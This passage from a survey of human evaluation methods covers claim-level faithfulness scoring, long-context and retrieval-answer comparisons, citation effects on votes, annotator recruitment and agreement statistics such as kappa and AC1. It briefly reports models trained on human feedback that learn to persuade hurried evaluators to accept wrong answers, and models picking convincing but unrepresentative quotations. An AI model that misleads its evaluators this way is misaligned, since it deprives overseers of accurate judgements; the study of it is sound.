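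In one test, three annotators judged each of 120 summaries, either with one overall score for faithfulness or clause by clause. A summary's clause score was the share of its clauses that the source supported. Clause-by-clause scoring reduced the typical spread between annotators from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 on summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on summaries of biomedical articles. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

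Some of this gain arises because an average of many small judgements varies less than one large judgement, even if the small ones are no more accurate. In addition, the overall scores for the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators. A stable score is still useful, and an annotator who marks clauses also shows where the mistake is.

The main risk of checking claims is that it misses omissions, because the list contains only what the model wrote. In *FABLES*, annotators complained about omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's, although both models' claims were mostly faithful. They also found that at least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the ending, which only someone who knew the beginning could notice. Researchers who use claim checks to compare two answers therefore need a separate question about what each answer leaves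 out. Another weakness is that when all claims count equally, naming the wrong murderer lowers the score no more than getting a character's hair colour wrong.

#### Judging only some of the claims

Krishna and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if annotators had judged a random half of the clauses. These scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%.

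They warn that sampling may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but note that systems at the time made many. That is no longer a safe assumption, since Claude 3 Opus's summaries in *FABLES* averaged only about one unfaithful claim for every two summaries. If a summary has a single false claim, an annotator who checks half of the claims has a 50% chance of missing it. Two strong models may differ only in such rare errors, so sampling loses the most information in the same comparisons where it saves the most work.

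#### Showing annotators the evidence

Krishna and colleagues tested whether annotators work faster when the relevant passages are highlighted. They planted errors, such as a wrong name or a negation, in 50 clauses from summaries of stories about 5,200 words long, and mixed them with 50 correct clauses. Annotators judged all 100 clauses with no highlights, with highlights from a program, or with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

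| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per clause | First five clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Program | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| By hand | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Highlights may be more useful in a pairwise test with one question per text than the overall result of Krishna and colleagues suggests. They conclude that highlights have almost no effect, but their annotators judged many clauses about the same story and got to know it along the way. Hand-made highlights nearly halved the time annotators needed for the first few judgements, and an annotator who answers only one question per text never gets past that stage.

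Highlights can also mislead. Even the best program put the right sentence among its first three suggestions only 61% of the time. Highlights can't show that something is missing, and annotators found them least helpful when the summary was wrong. Three of five annotators thought that highlights were no substitute for reading the whole source. Someone who highlights only the will and the sale for the question about the nephew has in effect already decided that the letter doesn't matter.

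#### Questions and reference answers from someone who has read the text

One person can also read the text carefully and write a reference answer for other evaluators to use. Literature students who knew the novels wrote NovelQA's 2,305 questions, with answers and supporting passages, and the researchers accepted about 79% of what the students submitted. For LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 questions about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the *LongAlign* team had experts read each text in full and write a reference answer, which at least two experts checked.

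Two doctoral students then scored answers from six models against these references, from 1 to 10, one at a time rather than in pairs. The students' scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with each other, and GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs when it was given a few graded examples. *LongAlign* takes this as proof that GPT-4 is a reliable judge, but GPT-4 never received the long text. It only compared each short answer with a short reference, for which people had already done the careful reading.

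A reference answer can be wrong or incomplete, in which case a better answer may lose marks. *LongAlign* told the two students to look for support in the original text when an answer made a point that the reference lacked. *LongBench Pro* (2026) uses other models' answers to find gaps in its references. Two annotators independently check each reference and mark any reasonable point from those answers that it lacks. An expert in long texts settles disputes.

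Several recent projects reduce annotators' reading by giving them summaries instead of full documents. *LC-Eval* (2025) has them check answers about several documents against three or four summaries. For *Gavel*, annotators filled in a 26-item checklist from summaries of legal cases, starting from a list that GPT-5 had extracted. Summaries are adequate for checking the list, but an annotator can't find a fact that the summary omits, and people who start with a model's list may check its entries more carefully than they look for gaps.

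*LongNovel* (2026), a test of errors in summaries of Chinese novels, employed 16 annotators trained in Chinese literature and set no strict time limit. Like *LongBench Pro* and *LC-Eval*, it used people to build and check a test, not to compare two models' answers.

### Pairwise comparisons on long texts

In *LongReward*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences from a model judge that scored answers on four criteria. The baseline was the same model without this step. Two of the researchers compared the models' answers to LongBench-Chat's 50 questions, in shuffled order and with the model names hidden. They rated each answer on the four criteria and then gave an overall verdict.

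| | Win | Tie | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 14% | 84% | 2% |
| Logic | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Faithfulness to the text | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Completeness | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Overall | 54% | 38% | 8% |

The trained model's win rate was 73%, counting each tie as half a win. It won 27 questions and lost 4, which is very unlikely to be luck even with so few questions. The largest differences were in faithfulness and completeness, the two criteria that require knowing the text to judge. Annotators who compared only the writing would have had little reason to produce this pattern.

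The weakness is that the two researchers were judging their own method, on the criteria it had trained the model to meet. They knew the questions and texts well, which solves the reading problem, but hiding the names may not have kept them from recognizing the trained model's answers. On a larger set of questions, those answers contained 33 facts on average and the baseline's 22, so a judge who knew this could often have guessed which was which. Judgments from two outsiders who had studied the same texts would have made the result much stronger.

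Zhang and colleagues also labelled 464 pairs of answers by hand and tested how often automatic methods chose the same winner. A model judge that received the whole text and directly compared the answers matched the human choice 57.1% of the time. A preference model that received only the question and the answers did slightly better, at 58.3%.

The human preferences probably depended on the text, and the 2024 judge probably used it poorly. The team's own method, which looks up evidence for each statement and gathers relevant points from every part of the text, agreed with the people 66.2% of the time. Without its check on faithfulness or its check on completeness, agreement fell to 57.8%, a bigger drop than from removing helpfulness or logic.

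Arena's *March 2026* (2026) describes Document Arena, a newer source of comparisons in which users upload their own PDFs, ask for a summary or ask a question, and vote on the answers. Some users will know their document better than any hired annotator, but others will have uploaded it to avoid reading it, and we can't tell from a vote alone which kind of user cast it.

### Do people judge long-context answers better than automatic metrics?

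Xiong and colleagues expected people to judge better than automatic metrics, and they were probably right about metrics based on word overlap. It is harder to show that people judge better than models, and much of the evidence is circular. The best model judge in *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, reached an F1 score of only 0.58 on unfaithful claims, where 1 would mean that it flagged all of them and nothing else. But the annotators' labels were the answer key, so the annotators could not be counted wrong. The test also included only 69 unfaithful claims and a judge from early 2024, so it can't establish how current models would do.

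Annotators' accuracy has to be tested against answers that don't come from the annotators themselves. On such tests, people can do very well or very badly with texts of similar length. Krishna and colleagues' annotators, who were paid for the time they took, judged about 93% of clauses correctly without highlights. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had three minutes, were right in 57% to 59% of cases even before the model had learned to persuade them. The tasks differ, and a planted negation is easier to spot than a well-argued mistake, but so large a gap is hard to explain without the difference in reading time.

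Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. The human experts in *LongBench v2* answered only 53.7% of its questions correctly, and on texts under 32,000 tokens the best model of 2024 scored 15.4 points higher than they did. People who can't answer a question may still recognise a good answer, especially if it cites the right passage, but they have no obvious advantage over a model judge that can read a million tokens.

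The advantage of human annotators over model judges therefore depends on whether they know the relevant text or have a sound reference answer, and have time to check what they don't remember. Researchers can test for this advantage at little cost by planting known errors in a few answers and reporting how many the annotators and a model judge each catch.

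## Tasks in which the model answers from retrieved documents

Many chat models now search for documents before they answer, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A pairwise comparison of such answers has four steps:

1. A user asks a question.
2. A search program finds texts that look relevant and places them in the model's context.
3. Two models each write an answer, often with citations that link a statement to a document.
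4. An annotator compares the answers, with or without the documents to hand.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-QA Arena*, cut documents into 100-word passages and gave each model the five that best matched the question. An annotator could read all five in about two minutes, compared with five hours for a novel. But unlike a novel's account of its own plot, a retrieved document can be factually wrong.

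### Faithful, true and useful

*Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset for training models to rely on their documents, defines faithfulness as the degree to which the context supports the output. By this definition, an answer that repeats a document's mistake can be faithful even though it is false.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a coat. The search finds a page from 2023 that gives 30 days, but the shop cut this to 14 days in 2025. Answer A gives 30 days and cites the page, so it is faithful to the source but false. Answer B correctly gives 14 days and explains that the policy has changed, but the claim is unsupported because the model learned it in training and has no source to cite. B is more useful, because a customer who trusts A may try to return the coat on day 20 and be refused.

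The annotator can't tell whether B is correct or the model has mixed up two shops, because B would read the same either way. Choosing correctly requires the shop's current policy, which neither answer nor the document provides. A model that isn't sure could give 30 days, mention that the page dates from 2023 and suggest asking the shop.

When retrieved documents conflict with what a model learned in training, it isn't safe to always reward answers that follow the documents or always reward answers that follow the training. According to *Faithfulness-QA*, even very good models often ignore the retrieved text in these cases. But methods that suppress a model's own knowledge often make it more likely to misinterpret the documents, according to *FaithfulRAG* (2025).

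In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to judge whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true. Their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, browsed the web and saved quotations to back up its answer. Annotators read two answers with their quotations, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose the more useful answer or called them equal. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or it was common knowledge, so annotators didn't have to research the facts independently. Each comparison still took about 10 minutes. Annotators preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser, with ties counted as half.

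Under these rules, A would probably win unless the annotator distrusted a page from 2023. Nakano and colleagues also warn that the method rewards models for picking quotations that annotators will find convincing, even if the quotations don't fairly represent the evidence.

A faithful answer can also rest on a poor source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models with web search. They used a model judge, checked against people, to compare 761,495 citations with the pages cited. In 30.6% of cases, the answer misrepresented the page or made a claim the page didn't contain. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

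GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations and chose unsuitable sources in 8.0%. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources in 12.3% and chose unsuitable ones in 30.1%. A single vote on overall quality could easily make the two models look equal, although a user would mainly need to check whether GPT-5 reported its sources accurately and whether the Haiku model chose suitable ones.

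### The same documents, or a search of their own

A study can give both models the same documents or let each system search for itself. *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, gives both models the same retrieved papers, and the search half of the Llama 2 Long study also supplied the documents. Differences in search quality can't decide such a comparison, so the losing model has made worse use of the evidence or written a worse answer.

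*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site of the same name where each system does its own searching. This is the better test for someone choosing a finished product, but a company that plans to connect a model to its own archive would learn more from a test in which every model gets the same documents.

Search can matter more than the model. OpenScholar is a research assistant that looks up scientific papers. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* describes a test in which 16 experts with PhD-level knowledge compared its answers with answers written by experts. They preferred the version built on GPT-4o 70% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o without OpenScholar 32% of the time, according to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *research paper synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026). For a version of OpenScholar built on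 a model much smaller than GPT-4o, with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 51%.

Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on and off. They ran the comparison on Chatbot Arena's general site, where users don't expect a search, and hid the citations so that they couldn't influence the votes. Of 544 votes, 143 favoured the version with search, 156 favoured the one without, and 245 were ties. Search helped on factual questions but not overall.

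On Search Arena, the version without search got 90 votes, its opponents got 126, and 99 votes were ties. This result is harder to interpret because the opponents included other companies' models and gave answers with citations. Users may have preferred the opponents because the models were better or because their answers showed sources.

### RAG-QA Arena

Han and colleagues compared models' answers with answers written by people. They had about 26,000 questions in seven subjects, including finance, technology and medicine. For most questions, annotators received the relevant documents with short answers highlighted, and combined all the highlights into one coherent answer. Language specialists checked a tenth of each batch and returned the batch if fewer than 90% of the answers were good enough. The medical answers came from an existing dataset.

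For the human evaluation, Han and colleagues took 100 questions from each subject. Three annotators compared each pair of answers, in random order, by these rules:

- Truthfulness comes first, so an answer with no untrue information beats one with some, and if both have some, the one with less wins.
- A claim counts as untrue if its truth is hard to determine.
- If both answers are entirely true, the one with more true or helpful information wins, which is how completeness counts.
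- If the answers seem equally good or the choice is too hard, the annotator records a tie.

A majority vote of three annotators decided each pair. If all three disagreed, the pair counted as a tie, so the ties include both pairs with equally good answers and pairs with complete disagreement.

| Model | Model won | Human-written answer won | Tie | Win rate, ties as half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
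| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.7% | 54.4% | 13.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 | 29.9% | 59.1% | 11.0% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.0% | 65.0% | 11.0% | 29.5% |

The comparison among models is fair because they all had the same passages. Comparing them with the human writers is less fair, because the writers worked from documents already known to be relevant, while the models had five passages that a search program chose and that might not contain the answer.

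The form of the opposing answer also had a large effect. GPT-4 lost most comparisons with human-written answers. When Han and colleagues replaced those answers with a plain list of the short answers they were based on, GPT-4 won 78.1% of comparisons and lost 13.7%, though much of the information was the same.

The annotators saw neither the retrieved passages nor any citations. Han and colleagues, who were designing a test for both model judges and people, argue that passages would lengthen the input and could mislead the judge if the search had found something wrong. They treat the human-written answer as a summary of all the relevant evidence, but an annotator who doesn't know which answer a person wrote can't use it to check the other one.

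Han and colleagues told the models to use only the passages, not their own knowledge, but asked annotators which answer was true. In the coat example, B would break the models' instructions, but an annotator who couldn't tell whether 30 or 14 days was right would have to treat both as untrue and would probably record a tie.

#### The model judge

Human votes on the full test set of about 16,000 questions would have cost too much, so Han and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. Its overall results were close to the annotators'. On the 700 questions, it gave GPT-4's own answers a win rate of 32.0%, compared with 29.9% from people, but it recorded fewer than half as many ties.

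The judge and the annotators agreed less on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.43 and 0.45 for the three models. Han and colleagues call this strong, which somewhat overstates it. For GPT-4's answers, the kappa implies that the judge and the annotators gave the same verdict on about 70% of pairs, compared with 47% expected by chance.

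The study's best-known result, that only 41.3% of the best model's answers beat the human-written ones, comes from this automated judge, not from people. The model was GPT-4o with ten passages, and with five it won 36.9%. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B were nearly tied with five passages, at 34.4% and 34.5%, but with ten, GPT-4 Turbo led by 40.6% to 38.1%. The number of passages can therefore affect which model looks better, even when all models get the same ones.

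### What citations do to votes

Search Arena shows users citations, and its votes suggest that people favor answers for their citations without checking them. Over seven weeks in 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations with 13 search models and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. About 22.4% of the conversations had more than one turn. Users could choose either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad.

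Answers with more citations tended to win. To find out whether it mattered what the citations contained, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a Gemini model compare each cited claim with the web page behind it. They then estimated how the number of citations of each kind was related to the vote:

| The cited page | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
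| Is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant |

The effects are on a log-odds scale. If two answers were otherwise equal, a citation lead of one unit on the researchers' normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, whether the extra citations were supporting or irrelevant.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with more cited claims also contains more claims, and a claim can be true and useful even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. Users may therefore have rewarded the extra information rather than the links. Still, if many users had opened the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

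The finding does not seem to hold for every group of annotators. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers voted, and 169 from ResearchQA, where the annotators had or were studying for PhDs. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a property rises by one standard deviation.

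| Property | SciArena | ResearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | Not measured | −10.1 |

A mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. An annotator can notice this without opening any of the sources, so the penalty shows that these experts looked at the citations but doesn't show whether they read the papers.

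The contrast with Search Arena is also smaller than it looks. Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of citation variety and number together. Ten citations have a lot of variety if each is to a different paper, and none if all are to the same one. When variety stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources, which adds clutter but no evidence. Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources an answer cited, which is closer to measuring variety. People may like seeing many sources but dislike seeing the same ones repeatedly, which would fit both sets of results.

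### What annotators should see

Annotators judging faithfulness need the documents and a quick way to find the relevant part. A good screen would open each citation at the passage that is supposed to support the claim, as the quotations in *WebGPT* did. Hou and colleagues also recommend tools that bring up key passages. The screen should show the surrounding text, since even a real quotation can mislead, and the document's date. In the coat example, the date is the only clue that answer A might be wrong.

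Marked passages alone don't show an annotator what an answer leaves out, so the annotator also needs the full set of documents or a list of the points a good answer should cover.

Annotators need more than the retrieved documents to judge whether an answer is true. In a second comparison, Nakano and colleagues compared their model's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit. Those rarely have citations, so the researchers removed the citations from the model's answers too. They hired new annotators and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. The annotators preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Nakano and colleagues trusted this result less than the one with quotations, because checking facts without references is difficult and often takes expertise.

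Citation style can also reveal which company made a model. Search Arena randomly showed answers in either a standard citation style or the company's own, and found no significant effect on votes. To measure the effect of the citations themselves, researchers could show a random half of the annotators the answers with citations and the other half the same answers without them. Any difference in the win rate beyond sampling error would come from the citations. The correlations from Search Arena can't establish that citations affect votes.

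### Irrelevant, conflicting and missing documents

A test in which every document is relevant and correct would be too easy. *Faithfulness-QA* cites earlier work showing that irrelevant documents can make a model's answers worse, so some questions should come with documents that are on the right subject but don't help answer them.

Documents may also contradict each other. In Han and colleagues' data, more than 200 questions had some short answers beginning with "yes" and others with "no". For a question about how far to trust Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, the human-written answer explained that Tor gives much more protection than ordinary browsing but shouldn't be a user's only protection. Annotators had to treat conflicting information as untrue unless the answer reconciled it. The rule is sensible for opinions and advice, but if two pages give different return periods for the same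 coat, the annotator needs to know which page is current.

As with long texts, the test should include some questions that the documents don't answer. Han and colleagues told the models to reply "I couldn't find an answer" in such cases, but that reply was unlikely to beat a full answer by a person who had seen the right documents. Llama 3 70B gave this reply to 25.7% of questions and the smaller Llama 3 8B to 12.6%. Their win rates, as scored by the model judge, were almost the same, at 21.7% and 20.4%. If every such reply lost, the larger model won 29% of the comparisons in which it gave an answer and the smaller one 23%, a much wider gap than in their overall win rates.

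Models sometimes fail to answer by mistake. GPT-4o at first gave no answer to 48.3% of questions. Han and colleagues looked at 20 cases and found that in 16 the model had reached an answer in its reasoning but failed to give it. After they removed the instruction to think step by step, the share of unanswered questions fell to 16.9%. Researchers who record in advance whether the retrieved passages contain an answer can distinguish caution from failure, and can report results separately for questions with and without an answer in the passages.

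### Recent studies of research assistants

The newest systems search repeatedly and write long reports, so comparing them takes much more work. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank reports from six systems, three reports at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. With 200 sets and two experts per set, that comes to over 300 hours, or about $10,000 at the average rate of $31 an hour.

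One expert mostly preferred reports that stayed on the subject and covered it fully, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems but not for judging citations or individual reports. When the researchers also asked about relevance, coverage and citations separately, and had experts check five to eight central claims per report, the evaluation time rose to 90 minutes.

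Hwang and colleagues put all the reports in the same format to hide which system wrote each one. They suspect that this may have hurt Elicit, a commercial research assistant, whose reports the experts ranked lower than the model judge did.

Annotators may also be tempted to judge long reports by the first few paragraphs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators followed a strict reading order. They noted what the question asked for, read each report in full without comparing them, reread the two side by side, and then made a forced choice and wrote down the main reason.

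Some studies are small because each vote requires so much reading. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) compared two research agents on 30 questions, with three evaluators for each pair of reports. The paper's agent won 12 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 8. If two of its wins had been losses, the agents would have had 10 wins each.

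## Who the annotators are and how far they agree

The smaller a study is, the more its result depends on who the annotators are. Researchers mostly draw them from four groups:

| Annotators | What they judge well | Whose preferences they show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | Whether an answer is clear and does what the user asked | People who take paid tasks online |
| Trained contractors | Whether an answer follows written rules | The company that wrote the rules |
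| Subject experts | Errors and omissions in their own field | A small profession |
| Platform users | Whether an answer met their own need | People who choose to visit the site |

Cost explains much of the choice between crowdworkers and experts. Petrova and colleagues paid crowdworkers £9 an hour, while Hwang and colleagues paid their experts an average of $31. But crowdworkers seldom check facts, as Bai and colleagues found when their annotators rewarded replies that contained dead links.

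Trained contractors agree with each other more, partly because companies select them for it. When Meta hired people to produce training data for Llama 2-Chat, candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test. In another, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed only if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Screening them this way makes sense if Meta wants people to apply its policy.

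Experts catch errors that other people miss, but they may want different things from an answer than users do. For example, a cardiologist could prefer an explanation that a heart patient can't follow.

Visitors to a public site such as Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted. But they chose to take part, so they may not resemble other users. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, argues in its post *HUMAINE* that open sites probably attract too many technically minded people. Prolific benefits if researchers believe this, but the claim is plausible.

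A study needs tax advisers as annotators to support a claim that one model gives better tax advice. If the claim is that the public prefers the model, the annotators should include people who would never visit a website to compare chatbots.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose two annotators compare two answers about renewing a passport, and one votes for answer A and the other for answer B. There are at least three possible reasons:

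- One of them made a mistake. Answer A gives last year's fee, and only one annotator noticed.
- They have different tastes. One likes A's short checklist and the other likes B's full explanation.
- The answers are equally good, and both annotators guessed.

Annotators may disagree because some made mistakes, because their tastes differ, or because the answers are equally good. The votes look the same in each case, but researchers should respond differently. Mistakes are a reason to give annotators better training or more time. A difference in taste is a real finding, because users will differ too, and a majority vote hides it. Equally good answers should count as a tie.

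Follow-up checks can help show whether a disagreement comes from a mistake, a difference in taste or a guess. Showing both annotators the correct fee should resolve a disagreement due to a mistake but not one due to taste. If researchers ask the same people again a few days later, those who guessed will often change their answers, while those who chose by taste mostly won't.

Taste seems to be a common cause of disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements by cause, starting with 100 examples from each of two datasets. Annotators often disagreed about how long an answer should be and how it should be organised. They also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers on average, but some want short ones, and a study that reports only the average won't show this.

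### Percentage agreement, kappa and AC1

Percentage agreement is the share of examples on which two annotators give the same judgement. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two people who choose between A and B by tossing a coin agree half the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for chance with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

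The two measures differ only in how they estimate chance agreement, but this can make an enormous difference.

Suppose two annotators judge 200 pairs. Each chooses model A's answer 90% of the time, and they agree on 170 pairs, or 85%:

| | Second annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator chooses A | 165 | 15 |
| First annotator chooses B | 15 | 5 |

Kappa adjusts the observed agreement of 85% for the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator chose A 90% of the time, independently and at random, both would choose A on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and B on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

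AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on hard examples, and it takes lopsided votes as a sign that few examples are hard. With two options, it estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of votes for A. Here that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.82. With more options, the estimate is the sum of π(1 − π) over all options, divided by the number of options minus one. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how consistently doctors read scans, gives this general formula.

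The same votes therefore look barely better than chance by one measure and very consistent by the other. Statisticians call kappa's low score in such cases the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) presents AC1 as the better choice. The problem also occurs with real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters assessed patients for schizoid personality disorder and agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, but one pair had a kappa of only 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76.

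The low kappa still reflects a real disagreement about when model B is better. Of the 20 pairs on which the first annotator chose B, the second chose B on only 5. The annotators agree that model A is usually better, but they hardly agree on which pairs are the exceptions. Their votes would be fine for estimating an overall win rate but nearly useless for studying model A's failures.

AC1 can also overstate agreement. If two annotators each chose model A at random 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs and kappa would be 0, but AC1 would still be 0.78. This is less worrying in a study that hides the models' names and randomises the order of the answers, because annotators could favour model A that often only by noticing something about its answers, even if just their length.

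When the votes are evenly split, kappa and AC1 are nearly the same, and 85% agreement gives 0.70 on both. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by also reporting the percentage agreement and the share of votes for each option. Labels such as "substantial agreement" come from a scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1.

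AC2 extends AC1 by giving partial credit when two ratings are close. On a seven-point scale with linear weights, ratings of "A is better" and "A is much better" count as five-sixths of an agreement, and ratings of "A is much better" and "B is much better" count as none.

### How far Llama 2-Chat's annotators agreed

Meta used AC2 to measure how far annotators agreed when comparing Llama 2-Chat with other models. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. They were near the bottom of the range when the two models had similar win rates, as in the comparison with ChatGPT, and near the top when one clearly won, as in a comparison with Falcon. Meta notes that people usually agree less on subjective questions, such as how helpful an answer is, than on objective ones.

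Annotators probably found it harder to choose between close models, but the formula for AC2 may also have widened the gap. With two options, 70% agreement gives an AC1 of 0.40 if the votes are evenly split and 0.56 if 80% of them go to one model. AC2 estimates chance agreement in a similar way, so it can be higher when one model is the clear winner, even if the annotators agree no more often. The percentage agreement for each comparison would have shown how much of the gap came from differences in how often annotators agreed.

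Meta also tried five annotators per pair instead of three and found no significant change in the results or in agreement. Extra annotators make the estimate more precise but don't make any two people more likely to agree, so the stable results are better evidence than the stable agreement that three were enough. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority will be right in 78% of cases with three annotators and 84% with five, a modest gain for two-thirds more votes.

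### Agreement on a wrong answer

Majority votes help only if annotators are right more often than wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, hurried evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the model trained on human judgements. If three such people voted independently, the majority would accept 72%, and with five it would accept 76%.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. All three might choose the passport answer with the wrong fee because it is better written. Similarly, if researchers told everyone to choose the longer answer, agreement would be close to 100%, but the votes wouldn't measure which answer was better. Researchers can detect these problems only by using examples with a known right answer, such as those with planted errors.

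### HUMAINE and the choice of participants

Petrova and colleagues designed the HUMAINE study to find out how much the winning model depends on who votes. They recruited 23,404 participants through Prolific, where the researchers work, and sorted them into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the US and UK. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and one person could belong to several groups.

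Every message from a participant went to both models. This kept the comparison controlled, but if only one model asked a question, the other also received the user's answer. The median conversation had six turns, twice the required minimum, and the median session took about 15 minutes. At £9 an hour, that comes to £2.25 per session, or roughly £50,000 for the whole sample. A small language model checked the messages for lack of effort, and Petrova and colleagues removed people who received three warnings.

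At the end, participants chose a model or recorded a tie on five dimensions:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 measures. The ratings overlapped so much that Petrova and colleagues reduced the 30 measures to four. For example, people hardly distinguished between completing a task effectively and reasoning well. This suggests that a long list of questions may not produce many separate judgements.

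#### Weighting the votes

Petrova and colleagues weighted the results so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the census population. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons among people under 55 and 45% among those 55 and over. If the older group casts 20% of the votes but makes up 40% of the population, the unweighted win rate is 57% and the weighted rate is 54%.

Weighting can correct for having too few older people in the sample, but not for ways they differ from other people their age. A 70-year-old who takes paid studies online may be more comfortable with technology than most people of that age. The weights also cover only age, ethnicity and politics, and Petrova and colleagues suggest adding gender, education and socioeconomic status.

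#### What changed with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best under a ranking model that allows for ties. The ranking is now out of date, but the differences between groups are still useful. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

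Mistral's Magistral Medium shows how much this can matter:

| Age group | Rank in the US | Rank in the UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 1 | 2 |
| 55 and over | 5 | 10 |

An American study that recruited only people under 35 would have named a different winner from one that recruited only people over 55.

Some of these shifts must be due to chance, especially since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were roughly similar in size, so chance should affect the political and ethnic rankings about as much as the age rankings. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 2.8 places.

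Older people also recorded more ties. For the overall winner, ties made up 12.5% of votes from people aged 55 and over, compared with 9.7% from those aged 18 to 34. For core task performance, the figures were 39% and 32%. A study that leaves ties out of its win rate will therefore discard a slightly larger share of older people's votes.

HUMAINE can't report kappa or AC1, because each participant judged only their own conversation. It can show that age groups differ, but not how often two people of the same age would agree about the same pair of answers.

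#### Why trust produced so many ties

Annotators declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, safety may be hard to judge from a conversation, or, as Prolific suggests, the question may often not have applied. This last explanation seems likely, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information.

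The form had no "not applicable" option, so the ties can't show which explanation is right. Adding one would separate people who found the two models equally trustworthy from those who saw nothing that tested trust. The 10% figure shows that people readily choose a winner even when they see no difference in trust, so a high overall win rate is weak evidence that a model is safer.

### Can model judges replace annotators?

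*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. In a smaller sample of these preferences, GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each matched it 68% of the time. A simple statistical formula that combined nine scores, for qualities such as coherence and completeness, also reached 68%.

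These figures probably make the models look worse than they were. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preference" is inferred from users' scores on comments. A comment counts as the preferred answer if it appeared later than another but had a higher score, even though users may never have compared the two.

Annotators also disagree with each other, and Jahan and colleagues don't report how often theirs did on these examples. If those annotators agreed as often as Anthropic's researchers and annotators did, even a judge that always picked the better answer would match one person's vote only about three times in four.

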